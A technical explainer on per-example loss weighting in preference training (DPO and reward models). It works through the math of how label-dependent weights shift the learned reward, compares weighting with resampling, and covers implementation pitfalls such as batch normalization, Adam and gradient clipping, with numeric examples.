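# Weighting individual examples in preference training, and how it changes the objective

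## What does it mean to weight a preference loss?

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a language model. Earlier stages teach the model to continue text and answer questions in a usable form. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers to change which answers the model tends to give. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x and two responses, one judged the winner (y_w) and the other the loser (y_l) by a person or another model. A loss function assigns each pair a number that shrinks as the model comes to favour the winner, and training lowers the average of these numbers. Weighting the loss means multiplying each pair's number by its own score, so that some pairs affect training more than others.

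### From comparisons to a loss

Judges often disagree about the same two responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, sent most pairs to three to five annotators, who either chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or declared neither valid. After the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair, 22% of the pairs scored zero because the annotators had split. A pair therefore has a preference rate q, the share of many repeated judgments in which the first response wins. Most datasets record only one verdict per pair, which is a single random draw that favors the first response with probability q.

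The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the preference rate to a hidden score for each response, its reward r(x, y):

probability that the first response wins = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. A preference rate of 75% corresponds to a difference of log(0.75/0.25), about 1.10. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these rates, because they depend only on the differences.

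Developers can estimate these rewards by training a separate reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded verdict. Minimizing the average loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the rewards that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

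The reward then serves to train the policy π, which is the language model itself. The usual objective is to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, which is the model at the start of preference training. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in its answers.

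This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line of algebra: for any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies coincide. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. With β = 1 the second response rises from 20% to 40%; with β = 0.5 it rises to 65%.

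Direct preference optimization, or DPO, runs this formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward of a response. Write u for the margin, here the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The DPO loss on the pair is then

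−log σ(u),

the reward model's loss again, with the policy standing in for the reward model. The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −38, so the loser is initially more likely. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Some steps later, the policy gives the winner −36 and the loser −44. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss has fallen to 0.313.

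Ordinary DPO already has a factor that people call a weight, which comes from differentiating the original objective. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size σ(−u), so a pair has the most influence when the model has the order wrong, and less as the margin grows. The factor starts at exactly 1/2 for every pair, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, and in the example it has dropped to 0.27 by the second measurement. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

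### The extra multiplier

A weight in the sense that matters here comes from outside the derivation. It is a positive number that multiplies the whole loss of one pair:

weighted loss = w(x, y_w, y_l) · [−log σ(u)].

With w = 3, the pair in the example starts with a loss of 2.08 and a gradient of magnitude 1.5 with respect to the margin. At a margin of 1.0 the magnitude is still 0.81, more than the 0.5 that a pair of weight 1 has at a margin of zero. It falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches log 5, about 1.61.

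The same multiplier works for a separate reward model, where u is the difference between the model's two outputs. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used one to stop prompts with long rankings from dominating the loss. According to Lambert, its labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the project divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs.

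Most weights have a more ambitious purpose, which is to account for differences between pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that DPO treats all pairs alike, and that its loss uses the direction of a preference but not its strength. Wang and colleagues multiply a reward model's loss by the annotators' stated strength of preference: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Where no human grades exist, a reward model's margin can replace them, as in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which computes its weights from the gap between the two responses' scores. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) base the weights on judged quality. They grade each response by how confidently a model produced it and give more weight to pairs whose grades are further apart. Weights could also depend on length. Model judges tend to favour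 long answers, so a weight could shrink as the winner's advantage in length grows.

Weights often reflect both the difficulty of a pair and trust in its label. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, describe an earlier method that learns weights from preference consistency, learning difficulty and the model's confidence. Their own method trains a small network to set weights that offset wrong labels. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, weight a pair by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, reasoning that training should concentrate on text the model would write.

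Some methods use similar scores but put them elsewhere in the formula, which makes them different from loss weighting. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a strength-dependent number inside the logistic function. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives each pair its own β and distinguishes this from a loss weight. In the example above, doubling either β or the weight doubles the initial pull on the log-probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.10. By the second measurement, the pull is 0.027 with the plain loss, 0.054 with the doubled weight and only 0.024 with the doubled β, because a larger β also makes the pull shrink faster as the model learns the pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) puts a reliability score inside the probability of the verdict, where a score of 0 reverses the label, which a positive loss weight cannot do.

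### Three questions to put to a weight

**Does it depend on who won?** To find out, keep the two responses, suppose that the other one had won, and recompute the score. If the number stays the same, the weight is label-independent. If it changes, the weight is label-dependent, and the pair has two weights: w+ for when the first response wins and w− for when the second does. Qu and colleagues write the loss in this form. With u as the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, the average loss over many judgments of one pair is

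q · w+ · [−log σ(u)] + (1 − q) · w− · [−log σ(−u)].

A label-independent weight multiplies both terms by the same factor, while a label-dependent weight changes their relative size and therefore the reward that the model learns. Most scores come in both forms, so the name of a score is rarely enough to identify which kind it is.

| Score | A label-independent form | A label-dependent form |
|---|---|---|
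| Stated strength | Average strength over all the pair's annotators | Strength stated by the annotator whose verdict the dataset records |
| Reward model's margin | Size of the gap between the two scores | Winner's score minus loser's, converted to a positive number |
| Judged quality | Sum of the two grades | Winner's grade |
| Length | Difference in length, ignoring its sign | How much longer the winner is |
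| Difficulty | How close the model's prediction is to 50:50 | The model's loss on the recorded verdict |
| Trust in the label | Typical error rate for the prompt's topic | Whether a second judge agrees with the verdict |
| Probability under the current policy | Product of both responses' probabilities | Winner's probability alone |

Zhou and colleagues use the product, so their weight does not depend on the verdict. The *GFRIEND* weight doesn't either. Its formula grades a strong winner 2, a weak winner 1, a weak loser −1 and a strong loser −2, but the weight depends only on the gap between the two grades. Swapping the verdict turns a strong winner and a weak loser (2 and −1) into a strong loser and a weak winner (−2 and 1), and the gap is 3 both times.

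Stated strength is a risky source of weights because it can unintentionally make a pair's weight depend on which response won. Suppose six of ten annotators call the first response much better and the other four call the second slightly better. A dataset that keeps only one annotator's verdict and grade gives this pair weight 3 if the first response won and weight 1 if it lost.

Some weights don't depend on the model being trained, such as an annotator's grade or the margin of a separate, frozen reward model. The weight that Zhou and colleagues use does, because it is the policy's own probability. They detach it, so the gradient calculation treats it as a constant and the optimizer cannot lower the loss simply by shrinking the weights.

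**Does the weight change over time?** Weights that depend on the model often change during training, but they don't have to. A developer can compute every pair's probability once, under the starting model, and use those numbers throughout training. A weight can also change without depending on the model, as when a curriculum raises the weight of hard pairs on a schedule fixed in advance.

### Why the change is easy to miss

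In code, a weight is one extra factor. Lambert writes the core of the DPO loss in four lines: the first two compute differences of log-probabilities, the third subtracts one difference from the other, and the fourth takes the negative log-sigmoid. A weighted version multiplies the last line by w. The function keeps its name, and a write-up can reproduce the derivation of the DPO loss from the Bradley-Terry model and add the weight in the next sentence.

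Weighting is also hard to detect from the training curves. Every pair begins with a loss of 0.693, so the weighted average begins at 0.693 times the average weight. Many implementers would scale their weights to average one, which makes the initial loss the same as in ordinary DPO.

The derivation does not cover the weighted loss, because it relies on each term being the log-probability of a verdict. A weight of 3 turns σ(u) into σ(u) cubed. At a margin of zero, the cubed "probabilities" of the two possible verdicts are 1/8 each, so they add up to 1/4 instead of 1. This may be harmless, but showing that takes a separate argument. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to losses scaled by preference strength, which they say are not based on any model of how people assign grades.

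Descriptions of weighted methods tend to imply that the objective stays the same. Wang and colleagues present their multiplier as repeated sampling of the pairs with strong preferences, which suggests a change only to the data. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which applies the loss of Zhou and colleagues to speech, says that the weighting "retains DPO's relative-margin objective". This is correct in that the loss still depends on the two responses only through their margin, but it doesn't specify which margin the loss favours.

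Zhao and colleagues go further and argue, in a proof sketch, that any non-negative, bounded weight preserves consistency, meaning that with enough data the model recovers the true reward. Boundedness is the wrong condition to check. A weight of 2 when the first response wins and 1 when the second wins is bounded, but it counts every win for the first response double. Their own weight avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which response wins, a property they don't mention in their argument.

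## Is multiplying the loss the same as resampling the data?

If the weights stay fixed during training, weighting the loss and resampling the data lead to the same minimum. A pair with weight 3 counts as much as three copies with weight 1. The two methods can still produce different models because training uses small batches, and one pair with weight 3 in a single batch does not have the same effect as three copies in three batches.

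### The identity

Let p_i be the probability of drawing record i from the dataset, w_i its weight, ℓ_i its loss and W the average weight, which is the sum of p_i · w_i. Then

Σ p_i w_i ℓ_i = W · Σ p′_i ℓ_i, where p′_i = p_i w_i / W.

The numbers p′_i are positive and add up to one, so they are probabilities, and the sum on the right is the unweighted loss on a dataset in which record i appears w_i/W times as often as before. W doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it doesn't change which parameters minimize the loss. For example, four records with weights 1, 1, 1 and 3 get probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the same as in a list of six where the last record appears three times. A weight of zero removes a record, which is why the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls data selection a hard version of reweighting. Importance weighting uses the identity in reverse, starting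 with the desired distribution and deriving the weights that simulate sampling from it.

The proof requires weights that do not depend on the model, because otherwise p′ changes as the model learns and no single resampled dataset matches the whole training run.

A record here consists of the two responses and the verdict. Two records of the same pair with opposite verdicts can have different weights, so a label-dependent weight resamples the verdicts as well as the pairs. If the first response wins at rate q, its rate in the resampled data is

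q′ = q · w+ / (q · w+ + (1 − q) · w−).

In the earlier example, six of ten annotators strongly preferred the first response (weight 3) and four slightly preferred the second (weight 1). The weighted count is 18 to 4, so q rises from 60% to 82%. The pair as a whole also becomes more common, with an average weight of 2.2. A weight that did not depend on the label would cancel out of the formula and leave q at 60%. NVIDIA's description of its scaled loss as repeated sampling is therefore correct, provided that the sampling repeats individual verdicts.

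### Why small batches break the tie

Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, estimates the gradient from a few records, takes a step against it scaled by the learning rate, and repeats. Weighting and resampling give the same gradient on average, but one method's estimates can vary much more than the other's.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, worked out the difference for two groups of data. The groups have shares a_1 and a_2 in the population but f_1 and f_2 in the sample. Reweighting corrects the mismatch by multiplying each group's loss by a_i/f_i, and resampling corrects it by drawing the groups at rates a_1 and a_2. If the groups have gradients g_1 and g_2, and g is the correct average, the variances of a single-record estimate are

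resampling: a_1 g_1² + a_2 g_2² − g²

reweighting: (a_1²/f_1) g_1² + (a_2²/f_2) g_2² − g².

In their main example, two groups make up 0.4 and 0.6 of the population but 0.9 and 0.1 of the sample. The second group therefore needs a weight of 6, and the coefficient on its squared gradient is 3.6 under reweighting and 0.6 under resampling.

An and colleagues then asked whether training can stay at the right answer once it gets there. Their model has one parameter, θ, and the loss has two valleys. The better minimum, at θ = 1, belongs to the second group, and the worse one, at θ = −1, to the first. Near θ = 1 only the second group has a gradient, equal to θ − 1. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the expected squared distance from that minimum by

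resampling: (1 − η a_2)² + η² a_1 a_2

reweighting: (1 − η a_2)² + η² f_1 f_2 (a_2/f_2)².

A factor above one means that the parameter tends to drift away. At a learning rate of 0.5, resampling gives 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55, and reweighting gives 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30. The same calculation at the worse minimum gives these results:

| Method | Factor at the better minimum | Factor at the worse minimum |
|---|---|---|
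| Resampling | 0.55 (stable) | 0.70 (stable) |
| Reweighting | 1.30 (unstable) | 0.64 (stable) |

Reweighting is unstable here because its occasional large steps overshoot the minimum. Nine steps in ten draw the first group and leave θ unchanged. The other draws the second group with weight 6 and multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so θ lands on the other side, twice as far away. Starting from 1.1, five such draws take θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and finally −2.2, which is in the wrong valley. Under resampling, six steps in ten halve the distance and the other four leave θ unchanged.

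A smaller learning rate η helps. The stability condition simplifies to η ≤ 2/w, where w is the second group's weight, so reweighting is stable at learning rates up to 1/3 and resampling at rates up to 2. But An and colleagues also built a case with V-shaped valleys in which reweighting moved away from the better minimum at a learning rate of only 0.12, while resampling stayed there.

The experiments used small neural networks. On a bank's marketing records, where about one client in nine had said yes, resampling scored 0.952 on a ranking measure whose maximum is 1, against 0.931 for reweighting and 0.928 for no correction. Both methods used Adam, a more elaborate algorithm than stochastic gradient descent, with its default settings. A learning rate tuned for the weighted run might have narrowed the gap.

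If preference weights average one, weighting multiplies each record's squared gradient in the variance formula by w², while resampling multiplies it by w. The two methods therefore differ little at a weight of 1.5 but a lot at a weight of 9. Weighting can also be less noisy than resampling, as it is near the worse minimum in the example, where only the group with a weight below one has a gradient.

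### What a weighted dataset is worth

Effective sample size measures how much precision is lost when weights are uneven. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose a dataset has 90 pairs of weight 1 and 10 pairs of weight 9. The weights add up to 180 and their squares to 900, so the effective sample size is 180²/900 = 36. The ten heavy pairs carry half the total weight, which makes the weighted average about as noisy as a plain average over 36 pairs. Milder weights reduce precision much less. If 100 pairs are divided equally among weights 1, 2 and 3, the effective sample size is about 86.

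Resampling can repair part of this loss. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, separate the weight that a group has in the objective from the number of its records in each batch. If group i has share s_i of the objective, b_i records in the batch and gradients with spread v_i, the variance of the batch gradient is

Σ s_i² v_i² / b_i,

and the best choice is to make b_i proportional to s_i · v_i. In the example both groups have a share of one half. With v_i = 1 for both, a batch of 90 light and 10 heavy pairs has a variance of 1/36. A batch of 50 and 50 has a variance of 1/100, the same as 100 equally weighted pairs. When the gradients are equally spread, then, resampling is the best way to fill a batch. Otherwise, the best plan combines uneven sampling with leftover weights.

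The dataset's effective size is still 36 pairs. Copying ten pairs to make ninety adds no new human judgments, and if two of the ten verdicts are wrong, the copies repeat both errors. Some forms of resampling also discard information. Drawing a new dataset of 100 pairs once, with replacement, leaves out about 52 of the 90 light pairs. Rejection sampling keeps each pair with probability w divided by the largest weight. Here that leaves about 20 pairs, made up of all ten heavy pairs and about one in nine of the light ones.

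A low effective sample size does not prove that the weights are bad, because the formula assumes that every pair is equally noisy. Salmani and colleagues recall the classical result that, in linear regression, weighting each record by the inverse of its noise variance gives the most precise estimate. If the ten heavy pairs have one ninth the noise variance of the others, the weighted dataset is as precise as 180 of the noisier pairs, while equal weights would make it only as precise as about 110.

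### Three copies or one larger step

Copies placed in the same batch act exactly like a weight, because the algorithm computes all their gradients before it changes the model. If the copies are in separate batches, each has a smaller gradient than the one before, because the earlier copies have already raised the margin, so the effect is not the same as a weight's.

*Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2010) starts from the principle that an example with weight h should count as h ordinary examples, and shows that multiplying the gradient by h does not achieve this. For a preference pair, suppose that each step raises the margin u by w · σ(−u), which is a very large step. Starting from zero, a single step with weight 3 takes the margin to 1.50, while three steps with weight 1 take it to 0.50, 0.88 and 1.17. With a weight of 30, the single step takes the margin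 to 15, while thirty steps with weight 1 take it to about 3.4.

Their remedy is to compute where many tiny steps would have led and move there in one update. For linear models, they found a formula for this that covers the logistic loss and other common losses. The formula does not carry over exactly to a language model, whose gradient changes direction as well as size along the way. The gap between weighting and copying also shrinks as the steps get smaller. If the steps in the example are a hundred times smaller, a weight of 3 takes the margin to 0.01500 and three copies take it to 0.01496. A moderate weight is therefore nearly interchangeable with copies in separate batches when each update changes a pair's margin only slightly.

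### Evidence from language models

The closest test of the identity comes from machine translation. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to translate from English into one language with plenty of data and one with little, such as Czech with 56 million sentence pairs and Romanian with 600,000. Training either drew Romanian more often or multiplied its loss by the matching factor. The size of the gradient varied much more between batches with weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with upsampling (0.62). Upsampling learned faster at all three strengths tested, but with enough training both methods reached the same validation loss, as the identity implies. With strong upsampling, models also began to overfit Romanian while the larger language was still improving. The strongest setting corresponds to a weight of about 27 on each Romanian sentence, so the difference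 is probably smaller for preference weights between 1 and 3. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) also treats the two methods as equivalent in theory but reports that sampling works better in practice.

A newer result seems to favor weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on general text and mathematics in a ratio of 7 to 1. Doubling the loss on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.7 to 38.6, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4 to 32.3. But that comparison holds the data fixed and changes the objective, so it does not set weighting against equivalent resampling. Their other runs allow a fairer comparison. With the doubled weight, mathematics makes up about 18% of the loss, close to the 20% it has in their unweighted 3-to-1 mixture. They ran both with three optimizers,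 the algorithms that turn gradients into updates:

| Optimizer | 7:1 mixture, mathematics loss doubled (MMLU / GSM8K) | 3:1 mixture, no weights (MMLU / GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 32.0 / 31.2 | 32.0 / 37.1 |
| Muon | 32.3 / 38.6 | 32.2 / 43.7 |
| ActGD | 32.7 / 34.2 | 31.6 / 40.0 |

The unweighted mixture does better on mathematics each time, by five to six points, and equally well or slightly worse on general knowledge. The comparison is rough because each result comes from a single run, and the doubled weight took effect only after the first 20,000 of about 57,000 steps. The 3-to-1 runs also contained twice as much mathematical text, whereas copying preference pairs adds no new data.

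Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a simple regression model, that no data mixture with a shared learning rate can match or beat separately tuned weights on both domains at once. One setting of that model's parameters fits both domains perfectly, so the advantage of weights is in how fast the model learns each domain, not in the final answer. Preference data with conflicting verdicts have no perfect fit, and none of these experiments used preference pairs.

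### How an implementation can change the weights

**Dividing by the batch's summed weight.** Many programs average a batch's weighted loss by dividing it by the sum of the batch's weights. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* does this by default. If a batch has only one record, that record's weight cancels and has no effect on the loss. A user who ran into this wondered in a PyTorch forum thread, *Weird Behavior in CrossEntropyLoss*, whether it was a bug.

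Larger batches reduce the problem but don't remove it. With the 90 light and 10 heavy pairs in random batches, a heavy pair should have nine times the influence of a light one. On average it has 1.9 times the influence in batches of two, 5.0 times in batches of eight and 8.4 times in batches of 64. Large models often train with one or two pairs per device, so a program that normalizes on each device before averaging can remove most of the weighting even if the total batch is large. The safe procedure is to scale the weights once, so that they average one over the dataset, and then divide the weighted loss by the number of pairs. When weights change during training, a running average can be used to scale them instead, as in Li, Zhang and colleagues' method.

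A program that resamples by weight and then applies the weight in the loss counts it twice, so a pair of weight 9 has an influence of 81. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a related error in a method for training a model on its own samples. Duplicated samples kept their recorded weights, so the total weight grew with each round of resampling. Neither the loss nor any standard diagnostic revealed the error.

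Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Kingma and Ba's *Adam* (2014) points out that multiplying every gradient by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so c cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This requires c to stay the same throughout training, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) explains. Doubling every example's weight therefore doubles the step under stochastic gradient descent but has almost no effect under Adam.

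Relative weights usually do not cancel. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a task's weight cancels for parameters that only that task uses, but not for parameters that several tasks share. Preference pairs all train the same parameters, so a pair's gradient still counts nine times as much at weight 9 as at weight 1. Using a separate copy of Adam for each group of data does cancel each group's weight, as *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes.

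Uneven weights can also slow Adam down. When noise dominates the gradients, Adam's denominator grows with the root mean square of the weights, while the useful signal grows only with their mean. For the 90 and 10 pairs, the root mean square is 3 and the mean is 1.8. If all pairs have gradients of similar size, progress in a direction they share is only 0.6 times as fast as with equal weights. A weighted and an unweighted run at the same learning rate therefore differ in effective step size as well as in objective.

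Most training programs use gradient clipping, which shrinks any batch gradient whose length exceeds a cap. Suppose the cap is 1 and a batch consists of one pair with a gradient of length 0.5. A weight of 9 raises the length to 4.5, and clipping cuts it back to 1, so the pair's effective weight is only 2. Nine copies in separate batches would all stay under the cap. In larger batches, clipping shrinks the whole gradient, so a heavy pair that triggers it also reduces the influence of the lighter pairs in its batch.

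## What reward does a weighted loss teach?

Suppose a program applies its weights as intended and training reaches the minimum of the weighted loss. That minimum determines the policy's margin on every pair, and those margins imply a reward, so a weight that changes the margins also changes the reward. A short formula gives the size of the change.

### The optimal margin

Recall the average loss on a pair whose first response wins at rate q and has a margin of u over the second:

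L(u) = −q · w+ · log σ(u) − (1 − q) · w− · log σ(−u).

Its slope is

L′(u) = (1 − q) · w− · σ(u) − q · w+ · (1 − σ(u)),

which is zero when

σ(u) / (1 − σ(u)) = (q · w+) / ((1 − q) · w−).

The left side equals e^u, so taking logarithms gives the optimal margin:

u* = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(w+/w−).

The slope rises steadily with u, so there is no other minimum. Qu and colleagues state this result for DPO and use it to design weights that cancel the effect of wrong labels. The result holds with unlimited data, fixed positive weights and a policy that can fit every pair.

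The first term is the margin that ordinary DPO learns. Under the Bradley-Terry model it equals the difference between the two responses' rewards. The second term is a shift that depends only on the ratio of the weights, so weights of 10 and 20 produce the same shift as weights of 1 and 2.

For a pair with q = 0.6, ordinary DPO learns odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of the first response, a margin of 0.41. If the pair instead has weight 1 when the first response wins and weight 2 when the second does, the odds become (0.6 × 1)/(0.4 × 2) = 0.75 and the margin −0.29, so the policy learns to favour the response that 60% of judges rejected. Training lowers the margin u from the first step, because u starts at zero, where the loss has a positive slope of (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.1.

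The effect on the policy's probabilities is much larger, because the margin is β times a log-ratio. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response against the second by 1.5^10, or about 58, while the weighted loss divides those odds by about 18.

A ratio of 2 can reverse the preference only on pairs where the majority is below two thirds. On a pair with q = 0.95, it cuts the odds from 19 to 9.5. When the weight varies between judgments of the same pair, w+ is its average over the judgments that the first response wins, and w− is its average over the rest.

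If a weight does not depend on the label, w+ = w−, so the shift is log 1 = 0 and the policy learns the same reward as without weights. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in statistical terms. If the weight is independent of the label given the pair, the weighted estimate of the preference rate is consistent. The paper's method breaks each response into a graph of reasoning steps, measures the graph's uncertainty, and lowers the weight as the average uncertainty of the two graphs rises. This average is the same whichever response is preferred, so the weight meets the condition.

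Hard prompts may have both uncertain graphs and more wrong labels, so low weights may coincide with wrong labels across the dataset. This does not move the optimal margin of any single pair because, given the pair, right and wrong verdicts have the same weight. Abas and colleagues also bound the bias from weights that do depend on the label by a quantity proportional to the share of wrong labels, but the bound covers only the bias that wrong labels cause. In the example with weights 1 and 2, the preference flips even if the 60:40 split is honest disagreement and no label is wrong.

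### When the shift is a reward

The shift on one pair is only a number. It amounts to a reward if each response has a score of its own and the shift on every pair is the difference between two scores. This happens when the weight is a product of one factor for the winner and one for the loser:

w = s(y_w) · t(y_l).

The weight is then s(y_1) · t(y_2) if the first response wins and s(y_2) · t(y_1) if the second does. The log of the ratio is

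log(s(y_1)/t(y_1)) − log(s(y_2)/t(y_2)).

Training therefore adds log(s/t) to the reward of each response, and the best policy becomes proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · (s(y)/t(y))^(1/β).

If s and t are the same function, as in the weight of Zhou and colleagues, the last factor is 1.

A product weight can also include a factor that does not depend on the label, since it cancels in the ratio w+/w−. Weights of this form are the only ones that add a reward. To see why, write w+ as √(w+ · w−) times √(w+/w−), and w− as √(w+ · w−) times √(w−/w+). The first factor is the same for both labels. If the log of w+/w− is a difference of two scores, the second factor splits into one part for the winner and one for the loser.

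**Dividing by the winner's length.** Suppose a developer thinks that judges favour long answers too much, and so weights each pair by one over the winner's length. Here s is 1/length and t is 1, so the reward of every response falls by the logarithm of its length. At β = 0.1, doubling a response's length divides its probability by 2^10 = 1,024. If annotators are indifferent between two answers, one twice as long as the other, and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the trained policy will give the longer one only once in every 1,025 times that it gives either. The longer answer gets a positive margin only if it wins more than two thirds of its comparisons with the shorter one.

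Similar-looking weights have very different effects:

| Weight on the pair | Added to a response's reward | Effect of doubling the length at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / winner's length | −log(length) | 1,024 times less likely |
| 1 / loser's length | +log(length) | 1,024 times more likely |
| Loser's length / winner's length | −2 · log(length) | about a million times less likely |
| 1 / total length of both | nothing | none |

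A length penalty may well be desirable. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in its training data. Yet in the dialogue dataset they used, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. They subtract α times the length from the reward and derive the matching loss, which has an extra term inside the logistic function:

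−log σ(u + α · (winner's length − loser's length)).

On the dialogue data, α = 0.01 brought the lengths much closer to those of the model before preference training. Dividing the loss by the winner's length imposes a penalty of similar size, since near 80 tokens, one more token adds about 1/80, or 0.0125, to the logarithm of the length. Park and colleagues chose α and reported it, whereas dividing by length sets the strength of the penalty implicitly. A weight of exp(−α × winner's length) would have the same optimum as their loss.

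Adding a term inside the logistic function subtracts it from the learned reward. At the optimum, u plus the term equals the annotators' log-odds, so u equals the log-odds minus the term. Park and colleagues want to penalize length, so they add a length term. Abas and colleagues want to reward well-reasoned answers, but they also add their term, a quality score multiplied by a coefficient γ. For a fixed score, the policy's implicit reward at the optimum is therefore the annotators' reward minus γ times the score. Their method still beat ordinary DPO in their tests, so the gain probably came from something else.

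Liu and Yan (2026) show in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* that subtracting a cost from the reward is equivalent to running ordinary DPO with a reference policy that already gives costly responses less probability. Weighting by 1/length at β = 0.1 therefore has the same optimum as unweighted DPO with a reference policy that makes an answer 1,024 times less likely each time its length doubles.

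**Reducing the weight of conflict pairs.** *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a video generator on pairs of videos in which the winner better obeys the laws of physics. In 51.5% of the pairs, the winner matches the prompt less well than the loser, according to a separate semantic score S. These conflict pairs get a weight of exp(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between the two videos' scores, and all other pairs get a weight of 1. This weighting adds a reward exactly, although its formula doesn't look like a product.

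A pair gets weight 1 if the video with the higher score S wins and exp(−gap/τ) if it loses, where the gap is the difference in S. Whichever video scores higher, the log of the ratio between the weight when y_1 wins and the weight when y_2 wins is S(y_1)/τ − S(y_2)/τ. At the optimum, the method therefore adds S/τ to the reward. With the paper's setting of τ = 0.02, a gap of 0.028 in favor of the other video is enough to cancel an 80% preference on physics, and a gap of 0.05 reduces the 80% to 25%.

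Meng and colleagues say that τ controls how strongly the method discards conflicting pairs, and that a very small τ removes them all. Every remaining verdict then agrees with the semantic score, so the score could have supplied the labels. The physical judgments would affect only which pairs remain.

### Weighting by a judge's confidence

A second judge offers a natural measure of trust in a label. Suppose a reward model J assigns each response a score, and the weight is its probability that the recorded verdict is right. With m = J(y_1) − J(y_2), the weights are w+ = σ(m) and w− = σ(−m). Their ratio is e^m, so

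u* = log(q/(1 − q)) + J(y_1) − J(y_2).

The weighted loss adds the judge's whole reward, including any biases, to the annotators' reward. If the annotators prefer the first response 60% of the time and the judge gives it a 30% chance, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 0.43 = 0.64, and the trained preference is 39%. If the judge adds 0.5 to the score for each doubling of length, then at β = 0.1 the policy favors an answer twice as long by an extra factor of e^5, or about 148.

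Multiplying odds is the right way to combine two independent pieces of evidence, but a judge fitted to the same labels is not independent. If the fit is perfect, J equals the annotators' reward up to a constant, and the optimal margin is twice what ordinary DPO would learn. A 75% preference, with odds of 3, becomes odds of 9, or 90%. Since exp(2r/β) equals exp(r/(β/2)), counting the labels twice gives exactly the policy that ordinary DPO would reach with half the β. In the earlier two-response example, the better response would rise to 65% instead of 40%. If the judge's score differences were half as large as the annotators', the effect would be the same as dividing β by 1.5.

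*Margin Adaptive DPO* uses the same mechanism by design. It takes its weights from a reward model fitted to the training labels, and these weights rescale the policy's target margin.

### What happens in trained models

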